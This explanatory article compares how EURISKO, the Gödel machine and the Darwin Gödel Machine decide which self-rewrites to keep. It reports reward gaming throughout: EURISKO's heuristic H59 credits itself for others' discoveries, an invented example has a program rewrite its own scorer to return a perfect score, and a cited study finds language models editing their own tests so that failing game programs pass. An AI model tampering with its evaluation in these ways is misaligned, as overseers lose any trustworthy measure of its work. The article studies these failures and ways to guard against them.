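# EURISKO, the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine: scores, proofs and tests as grounds for a program to rewrite itself

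## Self-modifying programs and the rules by which they accept changes

A self-modifying program is a computer program that changes its own code, rules or concepts while it is in use. In artificial intelligence this is usually called self-improvement, because the changes are meant to make the program better at its work. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1966, when he suggested that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that Good offered no mechanism. Any mechanism has to deal with the fact that most changes to a working program break it. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, described large programs as thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", where a random change usually produces an error.

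A program that rewrites itself needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, scored its rules by how useful they had been. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, rewrites a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing software) and keeps versions that do well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks.

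### Code as data

A computer keeps programs and data in the same memory. Source code is text, so a program can open a source file, replace a line and save it, even when the file is its own. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 encoded both data and programs as whole numbers, which let him write formal statements about other formal statements or about themselves. Lisp, the language of EURISKO, makes this kind of self-modification easy because Lisp programs are lists, the same structure they process. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) treats the Gödel machine's software as one segment of the string of bits that makes up the machine's state.

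*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) uses the formula $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$ to distinguish self-modification from ordinary running. An ordinary run changes the state $x$ under a fixed rule $f$, as when a chess program updates its record of the board. Self-modification changes $f$ itself, and the change has to come from inside the system. Where the system's boundary lies is partly a matter of choice. If an outside training program adjusts the weights of a neural network, the network does not modify itself, but the network and the training program together arguably do.

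### What proposes, what decides, what stays fixed

Every self-modifying system has a part that proposes changes, a condition that a proposed change must meet before the system keeps it, and something that no change can touch. The names used from here on are the proposer, the acceptance rule and the fixed part. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) puts the split between the proposer and the acceptance rule into two equations, given here without a term for randomness:

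$$\hat{S}_{i+1} = U_i(S_i, h_i), \qquad S_{i+1} = J_i(S_i, \hat{S}_{i+1}, h_i)$$

$S_i$ is the present version of the system and $h_i$ is a record of its recent history. The proposer $U_i$ turns them into a candidate $\hat{S}_{i+1}$. The acceptance rule $J_i$ then takes the old version and the candidate and returns the one to run next, which may well be the old one. Both $U_i$ and $J_i$ carry the index $i$ because an accepted change may alter how the system makes or judges later proposals.

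If the acceptance rule is good, a poor proposer mostly wastes time, but enough wasted time can put a task out of reach. Lenat reports that when EURISKO was applied to designing chip components, about one in 500 plausible candidates turned out to be interesting. He thought that at one in a billion, the task would have been beyond the computers of the 1980s.

The acceptance rule can work in stages. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), a framework for agents that extend their own software, an isolated interpreter checks that a new component loads and fits its interface. A component can pass this check and still be useless, so a separate evaluation tests whether its behaviour justifies keeping it.

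The three systems differ greatly in how much of the program is fixed, meaning that the program cannot change it, though its engineers can. In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, little is fixed beyond what the hardware controls, such as the clock, and the program can revise even the code that searches for proofs. Lenat at first let EURISKO change almost everything, but later protected a small core of code. On Koch's reading, the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite much of its own improvement code, but the criteria for selecting versions still come from outside.

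### Three acceptance rules

The simplest rule is to keep a running score of past usefulness. It suits programs made of heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest a plausible action without guaranteeing success, such as "if a program crashes, look first at the line you changed last." A debugging program might raise a heuristic's score when it helps to find a fault and lower it when it wastes time. The program then uses high scorers more and drops low scorers, and no one needs a theory of why the good ones work. But the score only reflects past results, so a new heuristic has no record to go on, and a good record in one kind of work may mean little in another. Someone or something must also assign the scores. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* describes how AM, the program from which EURISKO grew, used some heuristics to steer its search and others to rate what the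 search found. If a program can revise its heuristics, it can also revise the ones that do the rating.

A proof of future benefit requires far more. The designer must write down a utility function, a formal measure of what the system is to maximize. For a delivery robot, it might be parcels delivered minus litres of fuel burned. Because outcomes are uncertain, the system compares expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability. For example, a rewrite with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 has an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The system accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that making it has higher expected utility than not making it. In principle, such a proof can cover untried changes and consequences years ahead.

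A proof is constructed within a formal system, a set of axioms and inference rules for deriving theorems mechanically. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, which derives facts about whole numbers from a few axioms about zero and "the next number". A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier statements. For instance, "the robot stops" follows from "the battery is flat" and "if the battery is flat, the robot stops". Checking a proof takes no insight, which makes proof attractive as a machine's rule for accepting changes.

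A proof that a rewrite is an improvement is only as reliable as the formal system that produces it. A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as both "this program halts" and "this program does not halt". In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that every rewrite is an improvement. Soundness is a stronger requirement, because everything a sound system proves must be true of the thing it describes. If an axiom puts the robot's memory at 16 gigabytes when it has 8, the system may be consistent and still prove that a rewrite needing 12 gigabytes will run. Consistency depends on how the axioms relate to one another, while soundness also depends on whether they correctly describe the machine and the world, which no proof within the system can establish.

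A test on sample tasks requires neither a record of long use nor axioms. For example, the system might run the old and new versions on the same hundred programming problems and keep the new one if it solves more. This works even when nobody understands why a change helps, which is very useful with language models. However, the evidence is only statistical. If the old version solves 50 problems and the new one solves 56, the difference may be due to chance, and even a real difference applies only to problems like those in the sample.

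### Stability, and the trouble with an editable judge

The designs can be compared on stability and practicality. Stability is whether a change preserves the system's goal, its ability to judge later changes, and its working order. Practicality is whether the rule for accepting changes can be applied to changes worth making.

Stability covers a program's goal, its working order and its ability to judge, and each can fail separately. A delivery program that shortens its routes by dropping distant customers still runs, but no longer pursues its original goal. A misplaced bracket can keep the program from starting without changing its goal. Damage to the ability to judge is harder to spot, because the program may go on performing well for some time. Koch points out that deeper changes have wider effects. A bad edit to a local rule removes a skill, while a bad edit to the mechanism that revises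 rules can leave the system unable to notice and correct later mistakes.

The worst case is an acceptance rule that the program can itself edit. Here is an invented one:

```
def score(program):
    return sum(program(q) == a for q, a in samples)

def keep(new, old):
    return score(new) >= score(old)
```

`samples` holds twenty questions with their correct answers, and the current program gets 18 right. The proposer suggests replacing the body of `score` with `return 20`. The new version answers questions exactly as the old one did, so both get 18, `keep` returns true, and the system adopts the change. From then on every program scores 20, so a later change that deletes the question-answering code ties at 20 and is also adopted. Using `>` instead of `>=` blocks the edit to `score` only if the old `score` evaluates both programs. If each program is evaluated with its own copy, the edited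 one scores 20 against 18 and is adopted.

The example does not require an intention to cheat, and something close to it happens in practice. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could edit both the playing program and the tests that judged it, while the researchers measured real play separately and hid this from the model. On the game Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5, Qwen3.6-Plus's program ended at 0.0 but received 0.92 out of 1 on the model's own tests. GPT-5.5's program reached 7.4 and received full marks on that model's tests. The high marks alongside such low game scores show that the tests had stopped measuring play, whereas the low scores alone might mean only that the models wrote poor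 players.

Guo and colleagues then added a fixed check that compares the old and new programs on hidden games and returns only "accept" or "reject" to the model. When the new program is clearly worse, the system keeps the old program and its old tests. On Breakout, all six models tested scored higher on average with the check than without protection, and GPT-5.5 rose from 7.4 to 15.2. Each average comes from three runs that differed widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Some of it may also come from being able to return to an old version, since MiniMax-M2.7 scored 13.5 with the hidden check and 12.8 with a control that kept the rollback but relied on the model's own tests. GPT-5.5, however, scored only 7.2 with the same control.

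They also give a general reason to want outside evidence. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a rule rejects a harmless change and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a harmful one. For any rule that relies only on what the agent can see,

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV (total variation) is the largest difference between the probabilities that harmless and harmful changes give to any one observable event. If the two look almost alike from inside, with TV at 0.2, the error rates must add up to at least 0.8. A cleverer way of reading the same evidence cannot get below that.

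The obvious remedy is to prevent the program from modifying the component that judges its changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that approval of changes to evaluators and update procedures stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. The drawback is that the program can never repair a flaw in the judging component, even one it has found.

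If a program can revise the criterion it uses to judge changes, it needs some standard for approving the revision. Koch calls this problem the evaluative lock. Either the program uses the old criterion to approve the new one, so the change is valid by the old standard, or it uses a further criterion, which then needs justifying. Schmidhuber accepts the first option and lets the Gödel machine change its utility function only when the new one is provably better according to the old. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests running the old and new evaluators on the same frozen set of candidates, alongside a protected reference, to see which decisions change and whether the changes are right. This test is sensible, but it also depends on something the program cannot edit.

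### Practicality

A program that rejects every change is stable but never improves, so the practical questions about a rule for accepting changes are how long the check takes and which improvements it can confirm. It may be easy to prove that a subroutine will run twice as fast after a rewrite, but proving that a new way of planning will earn more reward in a city full of people requires axioms about the city.

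*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even with unlimited computing power, no automatic acceptance rule that always finishes with a yes or a no can both accept every change that is an improvement and reject every change that is not. The argument uses a simple measure of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Suppose the present program scores 0, and a candidate to replace it runs the acceptance rule on itself, then outputs 0 if the rule accepts it and 1 if the rule rejects it. The rule must then either accept a change that improves nothing or reject a real improvement. A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way, so such a candidate exists for every rule of this kind.

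The candidate is contrived, and the theorem still allows many rules that work well on ordinary changes. But no rule can give both guarantees for every possible program, so a designer has to give something up. A rule that requires proofs from a sound system never approves a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many true ones. A rule based on tests can instead limit running time and the number of candidates. The contrived candidate then fails because it runs the acceptance rule inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows. Both guarantees then hold, but only for the score within the time limit.

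A rule that accepts updates by test score can let a program get worse over many rounds. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs for twenty tasks. The first program solves all of them, but too slowly to meet the time limit on any, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 20. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but wrong on another. The test score rises by one each round, so every update passes the acceptance rule. After ten rounds, the test score is 10 and the true score has fallen to 10. This happens without any change to the judge or any attempt to exploit it. Occasional re-testing with a longer time limit would expose this particular loss, but Moser and colleagues say it is an open question how fast such losses can build up when the proposer adapts to the re-testing schedule.

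## How EURISKO revised its own heuristics, 1976–1983

AM, EURISKO's predecessor, searched for new concepts in elementary mathematics, starting with 243 heuristics and about 100 concepts from set theory. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) reports that AM defined several hundred concepts in its longest run, which took a couple of hours, and that about half of them were reasonable. AM found whole numbers, arithmetic and primes, and it conjectured that every number has exactly one factorization into primes.

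AM made new concepts by editing short Lisp programs. One tested whether two sets are equal. It took an element from the first set, checked that the second set also contained it, removed it from both and repeated until the sets were empty. AM deleted the check, so the program removed one element from each set in every round, whether or not the two matched. It returned "true" when both sets ran out in the same round, so it now tested whether they had the same number of elements. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) reports that this edit led AM to the concept of a set's size.

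Surprisingly, such crude edits produced meaningful mathematics, which Lenat later attributed to the language, Lisp. Lisp is closely tied to the foundations of mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas are short expressions in it, and a small change to one often gives another useful one. He wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

The success did not last. As AM built concepts out of earlier concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and editing them rarely produced anything useful. When AM reached number theory, it also had only its set-theory heuristics to guide it, and it began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. The same thing happened when Lenat added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry. He concluded that preventing it would require new heuristics for geometry, which AM had no way to make.

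### Spreading a heuristic over many slots

In 1976 Lenat tried letting AM's heuristics edit one another, as they had edited mathematical concepts. "Time after time, the results were terrible," he wrote. Each heuristic had an IF part containing its conditions and a THEN part containing its actions. Either part could be a block of Lisp code more than a page long, with nothing to mark which lines tested for relevance, which created a concept and which printed a message. Edits were therefore more or less blind, and almost always produced a useless rule or something worse.

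Lenat solved this problem by splitting the heuristics' code into smaller pieces. EURISKO stored each concept or heuristic as a unit, a record with named fields called slots. Lenat kept adding kinds of slot until each one held only a few lines of code of a predictable type. For example, many heuristics printed something near the end of their run, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands into it. After many such changes, no heuristic had a plain IF or THEN slot any more. The average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and edits to heuristics began to give good results much more often.

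Lenat rewrote one of AM's heuristics in this form. It deals with predicates, which are tests that return true or false, and it recommends loosening a predicate that is hardly ever true. Some of its slots are:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| If just finished a task dealing with | a predicate P |
| If truly relevant | P is true less than 5% as often as the average predicate |
| If resources available | 10 seconds of processor time, 300 memory cells |
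| Then add task to agenda | look for generalizations of P |
| Then modify slots | cut P's Worth by 10%, halve the Worth of its specializations, raise that of its generalizations by 20% |
| Worth | 600 |
| Average processor time | 9.4 seconds |

A change to one of these entries has a fair chance of making sense. For instance, raising the 5% threshold makes the heuristic apply to more predicates, and it still does something sensible when it runs. To make the same change in a page of unlabelled code, the program would first have to find the right number.

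EURISKO can also change the slots themselves. Each kind of slot has its own unit, which defines what may fill the slot and which units may have it. EURISKO can therefore create a new kind of slot the same way it creates any other concept. By Lenat's count, it did so about once for every seven heuristics it found.

### Topics, tasks and heuristics

EURISKO runs three nested loops. The outer loop picks a topic, such as number theory or games, and stays with it for minutes or, occasionally, days of processor time. Within the topic, the middle loop picks a task, such as finding examples of prime numbers that read the same backwards. The inner loop picks heuristics that might help with the task and runs them one by one, for about a minute each. At the end of every loop, the program records what happened and what resources it used.

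Each topic has an agenda, a list of tasks ordered by rating. A task's rating depends on the reasons heuristics gave for proposing it. AM had one agenda for everything, but Lenat gave EURISKO several because discoveries in a field of research tend to come in bursts. A program that left a topic between bursts would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

Before EURISKO starts the task at the top of an agenda, it checks whether the reasons for it still hold. Reasons often become outdated and rarely improve, so in practice the task's rating can only fall. If it drops below the rating of the next task, EURISKO moves the task down the list and checks the new top task. It does not need to recheck the tasks further down, since that could only lower their ratings too.

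The program then gathers the heuristics attached to the task's concept and its generalizations. This limits the candidates to roughly the logarithm of the total number of heuristics. A quick test in the slot IfPotentiallyRelevant rules out most of the unsuitable ones, and a slower test in IfTrulyRelevant checks the rest. When a heuristic passes both, the program runs the actions in its Then slots.

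If a task failed, the post-mortem usually put it back on the agenda together with new tasks that might make it possible. In a logged run on 29 March 1981, for example, EURISKO tried to find examples of perfect squares, a task rated 825, and found none. It then looked for applications of Square, the operation that multiplies a number by itself, giving as its reason that a recent task was "stymied for lack of such applics". After collecting 200 of these, it went back to the original task, now rated 512, and printed "Instantiated PerfSquare; there are now 200 Examples".

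Lenat also stored the loops as units so that EURISKO could rewrite its own control code, but its attempts always introduced bugs. The records were more useful for smaller repairs. If a heuristic's quick test took longer than its slow one, the program could detect and correct this, which happened many times with heuristics that other heuristics had written.

### Heuristics that work on heuristics

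EURISKO's heuristics read and change slots, and are themselves made of slots, so a heuristic can work on another heuristic or on itself without a special kind of rule for changing rules. Lenat describes one, R22, that looks for a type of unit with two slots that can hold the same sort of thing. R22 then creates a new heuristic that recommends studying the case where both slots have the same value.

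Functions have slots for their inputs and their output. When EURISKO applied R22 to the two inputs, it produced a heuristic for studying functions whose inputs are equal. Setting the inputs equal turns addition into doubling, $x + x$, and multiplication into squaring, $x \times x$. When EURISKO applied R22 to an input and the output, it produced a heuristic for finding fixed points, the values that a function leaves unchanged.

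In the 1981 log, EURISKO applied a heuristic called H1 to H1 itself. H1 was a rule to look for narrower versions of anything that is sometimes useful but usually not. EURISKO printed that some specializations of H1 were valuable "but over four-fifths are trash", and added a task to find more specializations. It soon had five. One replaced a condition about a concept's applications with a condition about its indirect applications. Another differed from H1 only in a printing command, where a number changed from 13 to 5. EURISKO then searched for uses of all five variants, but the log records none.

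Some of the edits in the log made no real difference. One copied a unit and changed only its Worth, from 305 to 71. A heuristic for removing duplicates found this copy and several others, and EURISKO printed "Hmf!" before destroying them. The slots had made an edited heuristic much more likely to run, but most edits still produced nothing useful, so the program needed a way to find the few good ones.

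Testing a new heuristic is also slow. EURISKO can test whether a concept is interesting by collecting examples of it, but to test whether a heuristic is useful, it may have to create a dozen concepts with it and test each one. Lenat had deliberately avoided separating rules about rules from other rules, but EURISKO eventually defined them as a separate category, and kept it because these rules took so much longer to run on heuristics than on ordinary concepts.

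### Worth and MyWorth

EURISKO scores units in two ways, each from 0 to 1000. Worth measures how useful the thing a unit describes is in its own field. MyWorth measures how useful the unit has been to EURISKO as a piece of data: how compact it is, how little processor time it has wasted, and how often changes to it or analogies with it have been productive.

Lenat illustrates the difference with EnergyGun, a unit for a weapon in the science-fiction wargame Traveller. Both its scores started at 500. Its Worth fell to 100 because many simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be safe from energy guns. Almost every ship then carried that armour, and ships that relied on energy guns kept losing. Its MyWorth fell to 400 because EURISKO had spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result.

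A falling score does not show what caused the fall. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range. When they declined, EURISKO formed the heuristic that a weapon with this limitation is probably not worth carrying in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, but energy guns had failed mainly because of armour. The scores were also open to manipulation. A heuristic called H59, for example, assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

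Heuristics in effect competed on Worth. One heuristic, R26, could use a lot of processor time. EURISKO applied R26 to R26 and produced a variant that ran only when there was plenty of time. Lenat reports that the variant's Worth rose while the original's fell, and that EURISKO eventually archived the original.

Scores like these rest on Lenat's explicit assumption that an action's appropriateness varies continuously with the action and the situation, so advice that suits one situation should also suit similar ones. He called this a useful fiction, because a heuristic's value can drop sharply from one field to the next. For example, drawing a diagram is a good way to test a conjecture in plane geometry, but it is often misleading in real analysis, the study of limits and continuity, because people tend to draw smooth curves even when the conjecture also covers jagged ones.

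### One change from start to finish

Lenat describes one self-modification in full. It began with a heuristic called H12, which EURISKO had used many times. Another heuristic was to try generalizing any operation with a long record of success, so EURISKO added the task of finding more general versions of H12 to an agenda.

When the task came up, several heuristics applied to it. One of them copied H12 and changed the main connective in the copy's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot from AND to OR. As an invented example, suppose the original test was "the task concerns a function AND the function has known examples". The new test would also accept functions without known examples, and anything else that has known examples.

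The new heuristic, H12′, passed its quick test much more often than H12 did. But it kept H12's slow test, which rejected all the extra cases, so H12′ was truly relevant no more often than H12. Its quick test was not noticeably faster either. EURISKO detected that the change had been a mistake and deleted H12′.

It then created a few new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier. Lenat lists three:

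- never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic;
- never generalize the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic;
- never change the main connective in a slot.

All three fit the one failure EURISKO had encountered, but they differ in how much else they forbid. A ban on changing any connective in any slot would also rule out many good edits. EURISKO treated most of the new heuristics as probably wrong or too extreme, so it gave each only a certain chance of being followed and kept detailed records of their performance. In the end it permanently kept the ban on replacing AND with OR and a modified version of the ban on generalizing IfPotentiallyRelevant.

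EURISKO adopted H12′ on the general rule that successful heuristics are worth generalizing, and had no evidence about whether H12′ itself worked until it ran the heuristic. The trial did little harm, because H12 was still there and H12′ did little more than waste time. A change that damaged other units before its score fell would have done much more harm.

### Results in mathematics

For mathematics, Lenat gave EURISKO about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics. The heuristics, which he had worked out with Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, covered most of what AM's 243 had done. Lenat reports that EURISKO considered another thousand concepts in about 500 hours of running and rated 200 of them interesting, and that people who later inspected those 200 agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, and seven were useful new kinds of slot.

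One of the new heuristics came from multiplication. Multiplying numbers is quick, but the inverse operation, finding every way to factorize a number, took EURISKO far longer than looking for a better method would have. The resulting heuristic was that it is usually worth searching for a fast way to compute an inverse function, even if the function will be used only once.

Four of the new slots were for heuristics only. Three of these held conditions for common disappointing results in newly created functions, which often gave the same answer every time, returned their input unchanged, or did exactly what the function they came from did. These slots let a heuristic check for such results directly.

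In set theory and number theory, however, EURISKO found none of the powerful, field-specific heuristics that AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored this ground too thoroughly, or that he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. His counts are also hard to compare with anything, because he decided what was valuable himself.

### Circuit design

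EURISKO did better in a field that people had barely explored, the design of three-dimensional computer chips. For each device it generated, it worked out how the outputs depended on the inputs, checked whether this matched any function it had on record, and rated the result. At first it combined basic regions of semiconductor and metal, and quickly rediscovered well-known components such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who advised on the work, thought this was too detailed a level to work at, so the team switched to designing the paths that current follows.

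Heuristics that favour symmetry then produced a small device, made of seven regions of material, that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at once. Lenat says the device became the basic building block of the team's chip designs. The circuit work took about ten times as much processor time as the fleet designs for Traveller.

These designs also led EURISKO to change how it stored information. Some devices had dozens or hundreds of parts, all listed in a single slot called Parts. One of EURISKO's heuristics recommended splitting any slot that had at least three times the usual number of entries. EURISKO therefore replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions, wires and so on, which gave later heuristics smaller and more uniform entries to work with.

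One design came from a bug that EURISKO had introduced. A program for examining a grid of regions first checked that a position was on the grid, then looked at its neighbours. The two steps were joined by AND, and a heuristic for generalizing definitions removed the first, so the program treated the right and left edges of the grid as adjacent. The result was a remarkably small flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. Lenat found the bug when he examined the design, and noted that the circuit would work if built on a Möbius strip, a band joined end to end with a half-twist.

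### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known results came from Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament in which Traveller players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and fight with them. Each ship has about 50 design parameters with around ten possible values each, so there are roughly $10^{50}$ possible designs for a single ship. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to look for the best fleet, and the result was a fleet of about 20 huge ships. Lenat gave EURISKO a similar fleet to start from, along with 146 units that described the game.

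EURISKO improved the fleet by simulating battles, each of which took between 2 and 30 minutes. After a battle it listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule fit, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, EURISKO kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different design next.

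This went on for 1,300 hours of processor time. About every 12 hours, Lenat looked over the results and removed heuristics he considered invalid. The changes to the fleet were random at first, but the rules soon steered them towards more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. EURISKO also arrived at the general heuristic that the best choice in this game is usually close to an extreme but not at it. Its 1981 fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and most were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles.

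Most of the other players brought about 20 large ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire sank about 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of its opponent's. After the second exchange, EURISKO had 70 ships left and its opponent had 11. After the fourth, EURISKO had 46 and its opponent had 1. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody involved with the program had played the game before.

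A few ships had special roles. In one simulation, a tiny lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet because the enemy could not hit it. EURISKO made it a rule to include such a ship, and then designed another that could destroy one in case an opponent had the same idea. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave the tiny ship alone at the front, repair all the others behind it and restart the battle as many times as necessary. The opponent surrendered before the ship was used.

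Many of the fleet's advantages came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit on the crew made no difference. Most ships also carried a single laser only to absorb damage. Lenat describes another design in which small fighters carried just enough extra equipment to reach the battle without a carrier ship, then discarded it. EURISKO had found this design more or less by accident and underrated it.

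Lenat said that these were loopholes in the game and that little of what EURISKO found would apply to real warships. He did not count this against the program, since the aim was to win the tournament. He thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped, because human players tended to design fleets that would be reasonable in real life, while the program followed the rules as written.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during a battle, for example, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. The changes made many of EURISKO's specific design rules useless or illegal, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held. The new fleet consisted mainly of fast ships with no armour, almost the opposite of the previous one. EURISKO also used its heuristic about near-extremes to design a ship with powerful weapons and practically no defence. The opponent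 in the final resigned because of that ship, without firing a shot, and EURISKO won again.

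## EURISKO's failures and the dispute over its results

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of 1000. Lenat describes examining it with some excitement and not seeing at first why it was so good. Closer monitoring showed that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

### How H59 reached 999

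EURISKO stores the origin of each unit in the unit itself. A slot called MyCreator holds the name of the person who typed the unit in, or of the heuristic that created it. Records like this let the program reward heuristics whose products turn out well, and H59 took advantage of them as follows:

1. Another heuristic proposes a conjecture, and EURISKO records that heuristic as the discoverer.
2. The conjecture receives a high Worth.
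3. H59 finds the conjecture and adds "H59" to its discoverers.
4. EURISKO credits every discoverer on the list, so H59's own Worth rises.

In an invented example, every heuristic starts at 500 points and each credit adds 25. Ten ordinary heuristics make two valuable conjectures each, so each rises to 550. H59 has its name on all twenty conjectures, so it reaches 500 + 20 × 25 = 1000. Its score rises faster when the other heuristics make more valuable conjectures. Those heuristics also keep their own credit, so no drop in their scores reveals the problem.

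The journalist George Johnson gives a similar account in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), based on interviews with Lenat. He writes that the heuristic, H59, did nothing useful and had in effect "learned how to cheat". H59 did not need any aim of its own to do this. Heuristics in EURISKO routinely edit slots, and this one edited a slot that affected its score. The program favoured whatever scored well, so it favoured H59.

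EURISKO often made ordinary edits close to the scoring data. SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, includes the log of 29 March 1981 in which EURISKO applied H1 to itself. One of H1's slots contained a line that gave H1 credit for any task it proposed. EURISKO copied H1 and changed a different word in that slot, so H1 would still get credit for tasks the copy proposed.

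Another edit in the log changed the formula that rated a copy's conjectures. The formula depended partly on H1's Worth, and the edit replaced H1's name with that of one of its variants. The formula also created a feedback loop, because conjectures made by a heuristic with a high Worth started with a higher Worth.

### Safeguards the program could edit

Lenat found this kind of failure very hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. Suppose he had added a check that only the heuristic running when a conjecture appeared could be credited with discovering it. The check would also be Lisp code, so a heuristic could delete it, weaken it, or alter the record of which heuristic had been running. A second check to protect the first would have the same weakness.

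An edit that disables the check can also raise the Worth score of the heuristic that made it, so EURISKO would tend to keep the edits that the check was meant to stop.

Lenat's solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This ends the regress, because the program cannot edit the last check. He does not list what this code contained. To stop H59, it would have needed to protect the scoring formula and also control which heuristics could write the names that the formula used, since H59 had changed those names without changing the formula.

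This kind of failure is now called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. It distinguishes wireheading from exploiting a badly chosen reward that the system still measures correctly. Choosing a better reward can fix the latter, but preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Lenat's protected layer was an early design of this type. The Darwin Gödel Machine later raised the same problem when it also gamed one of its scores.

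EURISKO's tricks in the Traveller tournaments were different because, although its fleets took advantage of odd rules, the simulated battles still correctly measured which fleet won under those rules.

### Damage that came before the score fell

A bad heuristic could eventually be removed for its low Worth, but only after it had run. During an experiment that Lenat calls daring but ill-advised, EURISKO produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and the problem ended when EURISKO happened to delete it as one of the first.

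As Lenat says, this was lucky, because if the heuristic had come last in the order of deletion, EURISKO would have lost everything it had learned about how to write heuristics, including its ban on replacing AND with OR. Lowering the heuristic's Worth later would not have restored any of this. The bans EURISKO had written after H12′ failed were more cautious, since each had only a certain chance of being followed.

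EURISKO's work on Lisp caused another kind of damage by introducing bugs into its own code. Lenat wrote units for 200 common Lisp functions, and about half of EURISKO's own functions had units too, so the program could study and change parts of its code. The Lisp function EQ checks whether two expressions refer to the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ was a narrower version of EQUAL, found that it was faster, and substituted it in places in its own code. A few of these substitutions were improvements, but most caused bugs, because two separate copies of a list pass EQUAL and fail EQ.

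EURISKO then examined which structures could be EQUAL without being EQ and which could not. This led it to the concept of atoms, the indivisible symbols from which Lisp lists are built. Once it had the concept, it could overwrite data that Lisp stores with atoms and so destroy the environment it was running in. Lenat writes that this was then hard to prevent.

Johnson mentions heuristics that did little except trigger themselves, which put the program in an infinite loop. EURISKO had some defence against this because it recorded how long each function normally took and could detect when one ran for too long. The defence depended on the control code that kept the records.

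When EURISKO edited that control code, it always introduced a bug. Lenat blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Changes to the control code could do the most harm, and the Worth score was worst at catching them. The control loops record when a heuristic fails, but if a loop itself fails, the program may never reach the step where it records what happened.

### What a high Worth guaranteed

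Worth was a summary of past credit. A Worth of 900 meant only that a heuristic had received a lot of credit from whatever scoring code was running at the time, or had started high and lost little. To conclude that the heuristic was useful, one must also assume that credit went to the heuristics that did the work and that the program judged their products correctly. H59 shows that the first assumption can fail completely.

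The second assumption was also doubtful, because EURISKO judged many of its products with its own heuristics, which it could change. Even if both assumptions held, the score covered only past tasks, and AM's set-theory heuristics had already shown that a good record in one field might not predict success in another.

A low Worth could also be misleading. Lenat gave EURISKO some very general methods, such as hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve the result. Few of them produced anything useful, and their Worth was fairly low, because writing a specific heuristic for the situation was usually more efficient. But in a new field, where the program has no specific heuristics yet, the general methods may be the best it has.

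Worth also did not guarantee stability. The score had no separate test for whether a change preserved the program's goal, its working order or its ability to judge later changes. Damage to one of these would lower a score only if it led to worse results and the program could still record them.

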